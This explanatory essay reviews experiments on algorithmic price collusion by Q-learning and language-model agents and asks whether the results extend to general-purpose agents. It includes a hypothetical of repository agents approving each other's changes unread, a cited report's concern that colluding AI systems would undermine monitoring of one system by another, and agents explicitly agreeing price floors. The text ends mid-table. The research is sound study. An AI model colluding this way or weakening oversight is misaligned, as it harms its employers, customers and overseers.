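# What pricing-collusion experiments can and cannot tell us about general-purpose AI agents

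## What do the pricing experiments show, and what is inferred from them?

Algorithmic collusion occurs when rival firms' pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody designed them to do so. Economists study it mostly in simulation, because firms rarely disclose what pricing software they run and market data alone seldom reveal collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, produced it with simple learning programs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, produced it with the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Writers on AI safety now use these results to argue that if programs with a single narrow job can start coordinating on their own, AI agents with much broader powers may do so too.

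### The repeated pricing game

Both experiments rest on a model of price competition that takes its name from the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Two or more firms choose their prices at the same moment. Customers then decide where to buy, or whether to buy at all. The products are similar without being identical, so a dearer firm loses many of its customers but keeps some. Firm i sells

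q_i = exp((a_i − p_i)/μ) / [Σ_j exp((a_j − p_j)/μ) + exp(a_0/μ)]

where p is a firm's price, a is the quality of its product, and μ measures how different the products seem to customers (with a small μ, they switch for a small saving). The last term stands for people who buy nothing. A firm's profit is its margin over unit cost, multiplied by its sales.

In the baseline of both experiments, there are two firms, each with unit cost 1 and quality 2, and μ = 0.25 and a_0 = 0. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns 33.75 if both charge 1.92, the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.65 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41 and leaves the rival with about 20, so the rival has reason to cut as well. The cutting stops near 1.47, where each firm earns about 22.3 and neither can gain by changing its own price alone. This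 is the competitive price, known in game theory as the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

Repetition changes the calculation because a firm can respond to a rival's price cut in later rounds. Suppose a firm expects its rival to respond to any cut by charging 1.47 from then on. Cutting to 1.65 would raise the firm's profit by about 7 for one round, then lower it by about 11.5 in every later round. The firm weighs those later losses by its discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Here the cut pays only if δ is below roughly 0.4. A more patient firm does better to leave its price alone, and so does its rival. Economists call this tacit collusion, where rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message. It troubles regulators because competition law typically targets agreements.

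Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory establishes which outcomes can last, from near-competitive to near-monopoly prices, but does not predict which of them a given learning process will reach. Finding that out requires running the process.

To compare one market with another, researchers use the profit gain:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

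If the competitive profit is 6, the monopoly profit 10 and the observed profit 9, then Δ = (9 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the firms earn as much as a single owner would. Because Δ measures profit rather than price, firms that charge more than the monopoly price score below 1. When programs must choose from a short list of prices, 0 is only an approximate benchmark for competition. In Calvano and colleagues' market, programs that picked the nearest available price above the competitive one would score about 0.12.

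### Simple learners

A pricing agent is a program whose only decision is what price to set. Those of Calvano and colleagues use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run values. Each row of the table is a situation, each column is a price the program could charge, and each cell estimates what that price is worth in that situation, future rounds included. After every round the program revises the one cell it has just tried:

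new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the program gives new experience relative to old. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, a cell with a value of 5.0 rises to about 5.04 when the program earns a profit of 0.3 and reaches a situation whose best value is 5.2. The program picks prices at random at first, then picks the highest-valued price more and more often.

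The baseline has two identical firms, each with a program that sets its price. The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and store only the two prices from the previous round. Each program therefore faces 225 possible situations and fills in a table of 3,375 cells by trial and error, one for each price in each situation. The programs start with no information about demand or each other. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of settings and stopped a session once neither program's top-rated price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. In the middle of the range of settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average, or several years of trading at a few minutes a round.

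The programs ended well above the competitive level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, Δ lay between 0.70 and 0.90, and it was 0.85 in the setting the economists examined most closely. With more firms, Δ fell to 0.64 for three and 0.56 for four, still above the competitive level. In the closely examined setting, both programs settled on the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of sessions. The rest ended with unequal prices or in cycles.

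### Language models

Few firms would let a program misprice their goods for years while it learned. Fish and colleagues avoided this problem by using language models, which are already trained. They first tested the basic pricing ability of five models by making each the only seller in a market. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, which it did in all three of its runs, so they used it for the main experiment.

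Two firms then competed for 300 rounds under the same demand formula, each through its own GPT-4 agent. In every round, each agent received a text with its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 rounds of history covering both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the agent also received two short files of plans and insights that it had written the round before. It replied with a price and new plans and insights. The agents could not exchange messages, and the text did not indicate that the competitor was also a program.

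Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. P1 also told the agent to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and told the agent that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Under P2, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the average profit of 28.6 corresponds to a Δ of 0.55. Under P1, prices were clearly higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

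In February 2026 the researchers repeated the P1 runs with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer. The average price was 1.79. The average profit was 27.19 (Δ = 0.43), and the median was 29.19 (Δ = 0.60). Prices therefore stayed above the competitive level despite a large improvement in the models. The rise in profit was smaller than GPT-4's under the same instructions, but the newer agents also had a different memory design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability.

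The two papers define "collusion" differently. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, where rivals retaliate against a price cut and so make it unprofitable. They argue that their programs learned to do this. Fish and colleagues count any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms reach without human design. They also look for retaliation and find behaviour consistent with it, but their definition does not require it. Without a definition, the phrase "AI agents learned to collude" in another source could mean either.

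### From a price to a code repository

A general-purpose agent is a language-model system that pursues assigned tasks with tools, messages and code, and has no fixed list of permitted moves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the agent as working in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again.

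Suppose four companies depend on the same software library for exchanging payment data and keep its code in a shared online repository that records every change. Each company assigns an agent to look after its interests there and gives it instructions. For several weeks the agents write code, propose changes, run tests, review one another's proposals and argue in comment threads. One company wants a security fix out by Friday, another wants support for an old database, and a third mainly wants nothing to break.

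Such agents might well coordinate, in the neutral sense that their actions fit together more than they would if each agent chose independently. They might all adopt one style of naming variables, which would help everybody. They might also come to approve each other's changes without reading them, because an agent that approves quickly gets its own changes approved quickly. No employer asked for or permitted this, so it would be unsanctioned coordination. Quick mutual approval is the closest equivalent in the repository to a high price, because it makes each agent's task easier and leaves someone else worse off.

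The two pricing experiments share five features that the repository lacks.

| Feature | Q-learning experiment | Language-model experiment | Shared repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | One of 15 prices | One number below a stated ceiling | Code, reviews, messages and tools, with new tools possible along the way |
| Conditions | One demand formula throughout | One demand formula throughout | Tasks, deadlines and the code itself change daily |
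| Counterparts | The same rival for the whole session | The same rival for 300 rounds | A few agents at a time, with replacements and newcomers |
| Likeness | Same program, same costs | Same model, instructions and costs | Different models, tools and employers |
| Feedback | A profit figure every round | A profit figure every round | Test results and comments, with no common score |

In both experiments, each agent also sees its rival's exact price after every round, so it always notices undercutting. A careless review, by contrast, may not be discovered in the repository for weeks.

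The table describes the baseline designs. Both teams later relaxed some of the features, for instance by adding random demand shocks or unequal firms, and prices generally stayed above the competitive level. But Calvano and colleagues note that they tried their extensions separately and that the model remains highly stylised. The repository lacks all five features at once.

### The inference

Set out in steps, the argument from pricing to agents in general runs as follows.

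1. Simple pricing agents coordinated on high prices, although nobody instructed them to.
2. General-purpose agents are more capable than those programs, and they also interact repeatedly.
3. Therefore general-purpose agents may also coordinate without instruction.

The first premise needs qualifying. Nobody told the agents to keep prices high, but the designers gave them the goal of long-run profit in a market where the firms together earn the most when they all charge high prices.

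A prominent statement of the argument is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. The report defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and says it can arise without developers intending it, since systems may learn that it is to their advantage. It draws on the Q-learning experiments and on field evidence from petrol stations. It then applies the argument to safety, because several methods for keeping advanced AI in check use one system to test or watch another, and would be less effective if the two cooperated. It cites the paper by Calvano and colleagues, among others, to support the claim that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous capabilities or goals. This claim goes far beyond that paper's experiment, in which algorithms chose among 15 prices.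 The report also describes most work on AI collusion as speculative or confined to simple settings, and collusion between language-model agents as highly under-explored.

Reid and colleagues go further and define algorithmic collusion without mentioning prices. It occurs when agents discover, while running, a coordination strategy that serves their individual goals and breaks the rules they share. They treat pricing as the "canonical setting" of a wider problem, and quick mutual approval in the repository could qualify under their definition. They consider collusion more worrying with language models than in its older form because it can emerge without instruction or detectable messages. But collusion between the Q-learning programs already had both properties, and the evidence they cite for this claim about language models is again a pricing simulation.

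Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, stays closer to the data. In its blog post *AI and collusion* (4 March 2026), it warns that AI agents allowed to set businesses' prices fully autonomously "could, in theory, learn to coordinate" without human instruction. It adds that the current reality of such agents may be modest, and that research on algorithmic collusion has reached no overall consensus.

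All three describe what could happen. But "may coordinate" in the conclusion can be read in two ways, and the evidence supports one much more strongly than the other.

On the weak reading, the experiments show that uninstructed coordination among general-purpose agents is possible. One good example is enough to support that claim, and the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments run on the same kind of model as a coding agent does. A general-purpose agent told to set prices against a similar rival would be in more or less the same situation as those agents, and there is little reason to think that giving it tools as well would rule out coordination. The weak reading is a sound reason to test and watch for coordination, but it doesn't indicate how often anyone will find it.

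The strong reading is that such coordination should be expected, and in the same form. Agents would settle on a pattern that benefits them at others' expense and maintain it by responding to any deviation, meaning a move that breaks the pattern for private gain. The evidence for this is shaky even in pricing. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning methods, excluding Q-learning, in a harsher market where goods are identical and the cheaper firm takes every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended in the competitive region. Language models kept prices up in that market when they posted one price each round based on the raw price history. When they instead set price probabilities every 25 rounds, based on a summary of past results, they drifted towards the competitive region against copies of themselves.

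The wording of instructions alone can have a similar effect. Fish and colleagues also ran an auction in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, so competition should push bids up to its full value and leave no profit. Agents kept an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value when their instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6 per cent when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more auctions. If one sentence can determine whether the effect appears in a two-bidder auction, the result offers little basis for forecasts about four companies' agents and a code library.

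The second premise does not justify extending the pricing results to general-purpose agents. It covers two respects in which these agents resemble or surpass the pricing programs, capability and repeated contact, but omits the five in which their situation differs. Greater capability would support the strong reading only if it pushed agents towards coordination, and it may equally make them better at spotting a profitable deviation. Repeated contact is also different in the repository, where agents meet again but seldom face the same choice twice. In the pricing game, a program can respond to a rival by reading one number and choosing another. For the strong reading to hold in the repository, an agent would have to notice that another had begun to review strictly, connect this with its own interests, and respond in a way that left the other agent worse off for being strict.

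## What makes the prices rise?

Economists disagree about whether retaliation keeps prices up in the pricing game. Rivals may keep prices high because each would punish a cut. Learning programs may instead drift towards higher prices through errors in their own estimates, with no threat involved. Language models may also draw on ideas about price wars from their training text. All three causes can produce the same price chart, but they depend on different conditions, so what carries over to general-purpose agents depends on which was at work. If it was retaliation, a similar result in the shared repository would require an agent to notice a strict reviewer and retaliate. The other two causes would not require this.

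### Reward and punishment

In a simpler pricing game, two firms earn 10 each per round if both price high and 6 each if both compete. A firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 14 for one round. Both firms respond to any undercutting by competing in every later round, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

A firm that keeps its price high earns 10 in every round. With discount factor δ, those earnings are worth

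10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

A firm that undercuts earns 14 now and 6 in every later round. Keeping the price high is at least as good when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 14 − 8δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 100 and undercutting only 68. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 14.3 and undercutting about 16.6, so the threat no longer deters undercutting.

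A firm that undercuts gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later round. The punishment doesn't have to last for ever. If the firms compete for five rounds and then return to the high price, the minimum δ rises only to about 0.51, and if they compete for two rounds, it rises to about 0.62. One round of punishment is never enough, because a loss of 4 in the next round weighs less than a gain of 4 now. The threat is also credible, since neither firm can gain by raising its price alone once both are competing.

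High prices don't prove that such a threat exists, so Calvano and colleagues looked for one directly. They took pairs of programs that had finished learning and made one of them cut its price for a single round, which economists now call a forced-deviation test. In the main version, the program cut to whatever price earned it the most in that round, given the rival's current price. The rival followed its learned strategy throughout, and the program that had cut its price returned to its own strategy in the next round.

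When one program cut its price, the rival retaliated. Where both had settled on a price of 1.78, for instance, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven rounds. In these sessions, the program that made the cut lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average. Across all sessions, more than 95 per cent of the cuts were unprofitable.

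Calvano and colleagues never observed a grim trigger, which they attribute to the programs' random experimentation while learning. Sooner or later one program undercuts the other by accident, and two programs using grim triggers would then be stuck in a long price war. The programs instead learned to resume cooperation, and in 92 per cent of sessions they returned to their usual prices from any starting point.

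The economists also removed the conditions that punishment depends on. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot react to a cut, and their profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse list of prices produces by itself. Short-sighted programs give little weight to later losses. When δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, below the level at which a grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price, Δ fell from 0.85 to 0.16. Δ rose slightly at even lower values of δ, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

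The forced-deviation test has a weakness, however. A firm that is not trying to punish a rival's price cut also lowers its price in response, because the lower price now earns it more. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the most profitable one-round reply to a price of 1.92 is about 1.66, and the reply to 1.65 is about 1.55. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, ran a forced-deviation test on their own learning agents and calculated how a firm that maximised only its current profit would have reacted to the same price path. Where the rival could see the cut, this ordinary reaction accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment. Their test for punishment beyond this reaction was inconclusive, though it had only about an even chance of detecting the effect they had planned for.

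Their agents used a coarser table and far fewer rounds than those of Calvano and colleagues, so the fraction may not apply to the original experiment. An ordinary reaction also cannot explain the whole pattern in that experiment, because a firm that maximised only its current profit would not have been charging 1.78, and after a price war it would have stayed near 1.47. The strategies that Calvano and colleagues' programs learned offer an explanation for the return to high prices.

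### Learning effects without threats

High prices have also appeared where retaliation was impossible. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, whose Q-learning programs chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The programs restricted output, which raises prices, and restricted it even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Arslan and colleagues also found raised prices among learning programs that had no information about their rival's price.

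*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) proposes an explanation called spontaneous coupling, in which learners' value estimates rise together, without any threat, because they learn from the same run of events. The paper demonstrates this in a game with two actions. Alice and Bob each have two dollars and decide whether to invest both dollars in a shared pool or keep them. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and they split it equally. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are as follows.

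| | Bob invests | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice invests** | 3.6 each | Alice 1.8, Bob 3.8 |
| **Alice keeps** | Alice 3.8, Bob 1.8 | 2 each |

Whatever Bob does, Alice earns 0.2 more by keeping her money, and the same holds for Bob. Investing is therefore like charging a high price, and keeping the money is like undercutting. Each player uses a Q-learning program that stores two numbers, its estimates of what investing and keeping are worth. The program has no record of what the other player did, so it cannot retaliate. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but in one round in ten it picks at random.

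In simulations with a high g, the programs nevertheless invested most of the time. Their behaviour ran in cycles:

1. Both programs invest and earn 3.6 a round, which keeps their estimates for investing high.
2. Now and then one of them tries keeping at random and earns 3.8, because the other is still investing. The estimate for keeping creeps up and eventually overtakes the estimate for investing.
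3. One program switches to keeping. Investing now earns the other only 1.8, so it soon switches too.
4. Both now earn 2. They keep their money in almost every round, so their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They invest in only about one round in twenty, so their estimates for investing hardly change.
5. Keeping soon looks worse than investing, and both programs go back to investing.

Each program compares estimates from different periods. Its estimate for investing comes mostly from earlier rounds in which the other program also invested, while its estimate for keeping comes from recent rounds in which both kept. Neither program learns that it would do better by keeping while the other invests, because the two switch at nearly the same time.

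More experimentation corrects the error. Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random updates with their averages, which makes the system simple enough to solve. For programs that start with identical estimates, they proved that cooperation always breaks down once the share of random choices reaches

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The threshold is two-thirds for g = 1.8 and about 0.18 for g = 1.2. Below it, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports separate simulations that partly agree with the formula. Coupling appeared at moderate rates of experimentation and disappeared at high ones, but it never appeared when g was below 1.4, where the formula allows it.

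Better feedback also works. If a program knew what the untried action would have earned, it would lower its estimate for investing as soon as the other program stopped investing. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that programs which update all their estimates at the same speed avoid the cycles and learn not to choose an action that is always worse.

Coupling also occurs outside this game. Banchio and Mantegazza show that it can sustain high prices in a simulated market and can lead bidders in online advertising auctions to divide the keywords between them. It has had mixed success in explaining other pricing experiments. Arslan and colleagues wrote down what coupling would predict for their agents before running the tests. About half the predictions got the direction of the effect right, and only one passed a stricter test based on confidence intervals.

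Programs can also push prices up by leaving their rivals out of account. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two firms whose programs treated the market as if no competitor existed. Each program tried out prices and recorded the profits, and it put any effect of the rival's price down to chance. Sales followed the formula

sales = 0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

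With no production costs, the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. The programs used a standard learning rule called upper confidence bound (UCB). It scores each price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus if the program has rarely tried it, and always picks the price with the highest score.

After two million rounds, prices ended near 0.40 when there was a lot of random noise in the profits and near 0.80 when there was little. The programs follow the same rule, so when noise is low they tend to try the same prices at the same time. The two firms' final prices were within one cent of each other in 69 per cent of low-noise simulations, compared with 3 per cent of high-noise ones.

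The formula shows why moving together raises prices. If a firm raises its price by 0.10 while its rival's price stays the same, it loses 0.09 in sales. If the rival raises its price by the same amount, the firm loses only 0.03. In a supplement, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) work through the extreme case, in which the two prices always move together. Each firm then estimates its sales as 0.48 − 0.3 × own price, and the price that maximises profit under that estimate is 0.80, the monopoly price. Each firm reaches this price because it attributes the combined effect of both price changes to its own.

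In Bichler and colleagues' study, most pairings of standard learners ended in the competitive region, but two UCB programs paired with each other kept prices near the ceiling.

When the two programs experiment independently, the link between their prices breaks. When Hansen and colleagues switched to a rule that picked a random price in 1 per cent of rounds, prices were competitive at every level of noise. Yet Banchio and Mantegazza's programs chose at random ten times as often and still cooperated. The amount of experimentation therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself, because its effect depends on how the program uses the results.

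It is also doubtful that firms would keep using programs that ignore their rivals. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compared "oblivious" sellers, whose programs ignore competitors' prices, with "informed" sellers, whose programs use those prices when estimating demand. Both estimated demand from past sales, picked the price that looked best and added a small random change to keep learning. When two oblivious sellers steadily reduced their experimentation, prices varied from run to run under the same settings and could end up near the competitive level, near the monopoly level or in between. When they kept experimenting at a constant rate, prices converged to the competitive level.

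In a mixed market, the informed sellers earned more than the oblivious ones. Wu and Zeevi therefore treated the choice of program as a separate game and found one stable outcome, in which every seller is informed and prices are competitive. Two oblivious sellers may reach high prices by chance, but each has reason to switch to a better program.

### Retaliation or artefact?

These results have led some economists to suspect that much apparent algorithmic collusion comes from how researchers build and train the programs. Banchio and Mantegazza credit Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) with showing that the feedback learners receive about demand affects the prices they reach in a simulated market. If changing the feedback changes the result, the high price may be better evidence about the software than about competition. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive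 Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that poor exploration can produce outcomes that merely look like collusion.

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) question whether collusion by Q-learning programs matters in practice. They accept that the programs can learn collusive strategies, but only over periods too long to matter to a firm. The competitors also have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and prices, start at the same moment, and stay with it even though the first alternative they could try would earn more. They think firms could hardly synchronise this closely without an explicit cartel agreement. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that competition agencies do not yet have reason to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or write them with collusive intent.

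Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They too do not count high prices as collusion when the prices come from a failure to learn, and they checked how well their programs had learned. In about half the sessions in the setting they examined most closely, each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's. On average, the programs gave up only about 0.2 per cent of the profit they could have earned. In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, by contrast, a program gives up money every time it invests. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, a simulation study in which programs take turns setting prices, also finds collusive equilibria when the programs have few prices to choose from.

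The memory test also suggests that coupling alone did not drive prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. If it had, programs without memory should have reached high prices too, but they priced close to the competitive level. This doesn't contradict Banchio and Mantegazza's result, because their programs never stopped experimenting, while Calvano and colleagues' programs experimented widely at first and then less and less. The two experiments probably show different causes of high prices.

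Den Boer and colleagues' practical objections remain despite the evidence of retaliation. Calvano and colleagues report that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and suggest that firms could train their programs in simulated markets beforehand. But they call the time scale an open issue and say that researchers still need to test different kinds of algorithm against each other. Their experiment shows that simple programs can learn to punish, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen outside the laboratory.

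### What language models already know

Language models reach high prices far faster than Q-learning programs, because they have no table of values to fill in. Nothing suggests that GPT-4's parameters changed during play in Fish and colleagues' experiment, but it could draw on the price history, its own notes, and whatever it had learned about competition from its training text.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, P1 and P2, which differed only in the last few lines of their opening paragraph. P1 led to higher prices. In their plans, agents given P1 put more emphasis on avoiding price wars, maintaining price levels and reacting to the competitor, while agents given P2 wrote more about undercutting and trying out new prices.

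The instructions could have changed the plans and the prices separately, so this correlation doesn't show that the plans affected the prices. To test whether they did, Fish and colleagues altered the plans directly. They reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the agent's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session, and let the agent choose its price again. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. Passages about undercutting and exploring lowered prices.

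Researchers can change a language model's written reasoning and leave everything else as it was, which they can't do with people. Fish and colleagues compare their findings with a study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), in which managers with stronger cognitive skills tended to favour high prices and those with weaker skills undercutting. In that study, cognitive ability might have affected prices directly, whatever the managers believed about undercutting.

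The replacement test provides good evidence that concern about price wars raises the agents' prices, but it doesn't establish where the concern comes from. The training text is the obvious candidate because the instructions never mention price wars, though an agent could also have formed the concern after seeing profits fall during the session. The result is less surprising than it may seem, because the experiment gives the agent its own notes to read before every decision, and an agent that cut its price after reading a warning against price wars would be ignoring its own plan.

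Prior knowledge may also supply the threat of punishment. Fish and colleagues found that their agents tended to follow a competitor's low price with low prices of their own. The effect faded over several rounds and was stronger under P1. This pattern fits reward and punishment, but the agents may also have been making ordinary adjustments to a cheaper competitor, a possibility raised by Arslan and colleagues' calculation. Fish and colleagues' evidence comes from the prices that the agents happened to choose, whereas Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut and compared the agents' profits with and without it.

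A pricing agent built on a language model does not always need an elaborate theory of its rival. Bichler and colleagues studied agents that set price probabilities every 25 rounds and drifted towards competitive prices. They found that a simple search rule could explain this behaviour. The rule keeps most of the previous probabilities, shifts some weight to recently profitable prices and tries only a few higher ones. Agents that chose a price every round from the raw history of recent rounds kept prices high. A language model may know about price wars in both arrangements, but that knowledge affects prices only if the task leads the model to use it.

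### What each cause needs

Reward and punishment work only if an agent can recognise its partner, will meet it again and can detect a breach. In theory, firms that cannot see a rival's price can still punish on the basis of indirect signs, such as a fall in sales. Later losses must also matter enough to outweigh the immediate gain from a breach. In the repository, an agent would have to tell which other agent had started to review strictly and make things harder for that agent in particular. If it slowed down everyone's changes instead, agents that had kept to the pattern would suffer too, and the threat would deter much less.

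Spontaneous coupling requires agents that learn as they go from the same run of events and seldom test the alternatives independently, but it does not require recognition or visible breaches. Most of the evidence comes from programs that keep a numerical estimate for each action. A language-model agent with fixed parameters has no such estimates, and the nearest equivalent would be notes that it carries from one task to the next. If all four companies' agents had a smooth week after approving changes quickly, each might note that quick approval works, and their habits could shift together although none was responding to the others. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments on coupling did not test agents of this kind.

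Prior knowledge can affect an agent's first decision, before any partner has done anything to reward or punish, but only if the situation closely resembles one in the training text that has a ready-made response. Price competition is a familiar subject, and the usual advice includes not starting a price war. Code review is familiar too, but much of the advice about it is to read carefully and reject bad changes. In the repository, a model's prior knowledge could therefore discourage quick mutual approval as easily as encourage it.

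## Does coordination survive when the possible actions are not fixed in advance?

In both of the original pricing experiments, agents could only set prices. An agent in the shared repository can write code, rename a file, ask a question, delay a review or build a new tool. This wider range of actions makes coordination by trial and error much harder. It may matter less for agents that can discuss a plan or that tend to make the same choice anyway.

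### What a list of prices provides

When firms choose from a list of prices, the way to cooperate is obvious. Between the competitive and monopoly levels, both firms earn more if both raise their prices. Because the prices lie on a common scale, each firm can also see how far the other has gone. If both have been charging 1.80 and one charges 1.60, it has clearly undercut the other.

A short list of prices also makes learning by trial and error practical. Each of Calvano and colleagues' programs fills in a table with n³ cells, where n is the number of possible prices, so going from 15 prices to 100 would enlarge the table from 3,375 cells to a million. A table like this also can't include actions that nobody has thought of yet.

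Known rules also speed up learning. In the market of Bichler and colleagues, a firm that sees its rival's price can calculate what every other price on the list would have earned. When both learners used this information, they settled in the competitive region within the first 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from the results of their own choices took a median of 600,000 rounds. An agent that has just approved a change in the repository cannot calculate what it would have gained by rejecting it or suggesting a different design.

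Suppose two of the four companies' agents would both benefit from going easy on each other. Nothing they can do in the repository is equivalent to raising a price. They could approve each other's changes faster, divide the files between them, trade support in design disputes or postpone a troublesome test. An agent that follows one of these plans gains little if its partner follows another, so they first have to settle on the same one.

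Once agents have settled on a plan, they have to agree on what counts as keeping to it. If two agents plan to approve each other's changes quickly, one might approve after a day, approve with two critical comments, or reject a change that would have broken its employer's database. The other could reasonably see any of these as a breach or as normal work, whereas a price of 1.60 in a pricing experiment needs no such interpretation.

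### Larger menus

Having more actions to choose from does not by itself stop language models from coordinating. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents running the same model a table of payoffs and had each agent choose one action at the same time, with no messages or history. They scored the joint result from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. Scores were largely stable as the number of actions grew from two to ten. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, averaged 0.89 with two actions and 0.97 with ten.

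Teams had more trouble, and most scores fell below 0 when Sinishaw and colleagues put agents in teams of two or three and added a third action. They suggest the number of combinations may be responsible. A team of three can split between two actions in four ways and among three actions in ten, so two such teams face 100 combinations instead of 16. The two strongest models might have coped better, but the researchers left them out of the team games because of cost. All the agents also had a complete list of actions and payoffs, which an agent working in a repository would not have.

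*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested a choice with more than one dimension. In each of 50 rounds, two firms each decided how much of two products, A and B, to make, without exchanging messages. The price of each product was 100 minus half the two firms' combined output of it. In the main version, one firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

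If the firms compete in both markets, each earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only the product it can produce for less, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. Competition authorities call this market division. Each firm still has an incentive to enter the other's market, because also making 20 units of its rival's product would earn it an extra 200 in that round, while costing the rival 600.

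In a run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the market completely, and neither returned to a product it had given up. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73 per cent of its competitive level. The agents could choose from many more combinations than a firm setting one price, yet they reached a plan with an equally clear boundary. Each agent saw its share of both markets, so any share below 100 per cent in its own market would have revealed a breach.

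The set-up made this plan easier to find because the costs indicated which firm should take which product, and the instructions mentioned that making none of a product might be profitable, especially when its costs were high. With equal costs of 50, the choice is less obvious. Each firm earns 1,250 a round if they divide the products, whichever firm takes which, and the same if each makes 25 units of both. Under competition, each earns about 1,111. Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 under equal costs and report that market concentration and consumer surplus again differed significantly from the competitive benchmark. But the experimenters had still chosen the products, and each firm decided only how much of each to make.

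### Putting a plan into words

Agents that can talk do not need to find a plan by trial and error, because one can describe an arrangement that nobody has tried and another can ask what it covers before agreeing. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a research post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a Bertrand pricing game with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3.

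One agent had warned in round 1 that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and had offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". This was a proposal to divide the market rather than set a price floor. A Q-learning program can only try the prices it has, while a language model can suggest an arrangement it knows from elsewhere, which other agents can understand before anyone has tested it.

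Anthropic also removed every direct channel and found that the agents matched one another's prices "to the penny" through a public listings board. It calls this collusion too, but reports neither the price levels nor the number of runs. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, since sellers with identical costs would also tend to charge the same price if they competed hard. The agreed price floors are better evidence of coordination, but without price levels we cannot tell how much the agents gained from them.

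An agreement can also fail to raise profits. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied a market in which sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. They ran twenty sessions of 30 rounds each, and the sellers could message each other in only ten of them. All the sellers used GPT-4.1.

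A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read the sellers' reasoning without their messages and scored it for coordination. Sellers that could send messages scored higher. They also asked for higher prices, which the researchers measured directly. The gains are much less clear:

| | With seller messages | Without |
|---|---|---|
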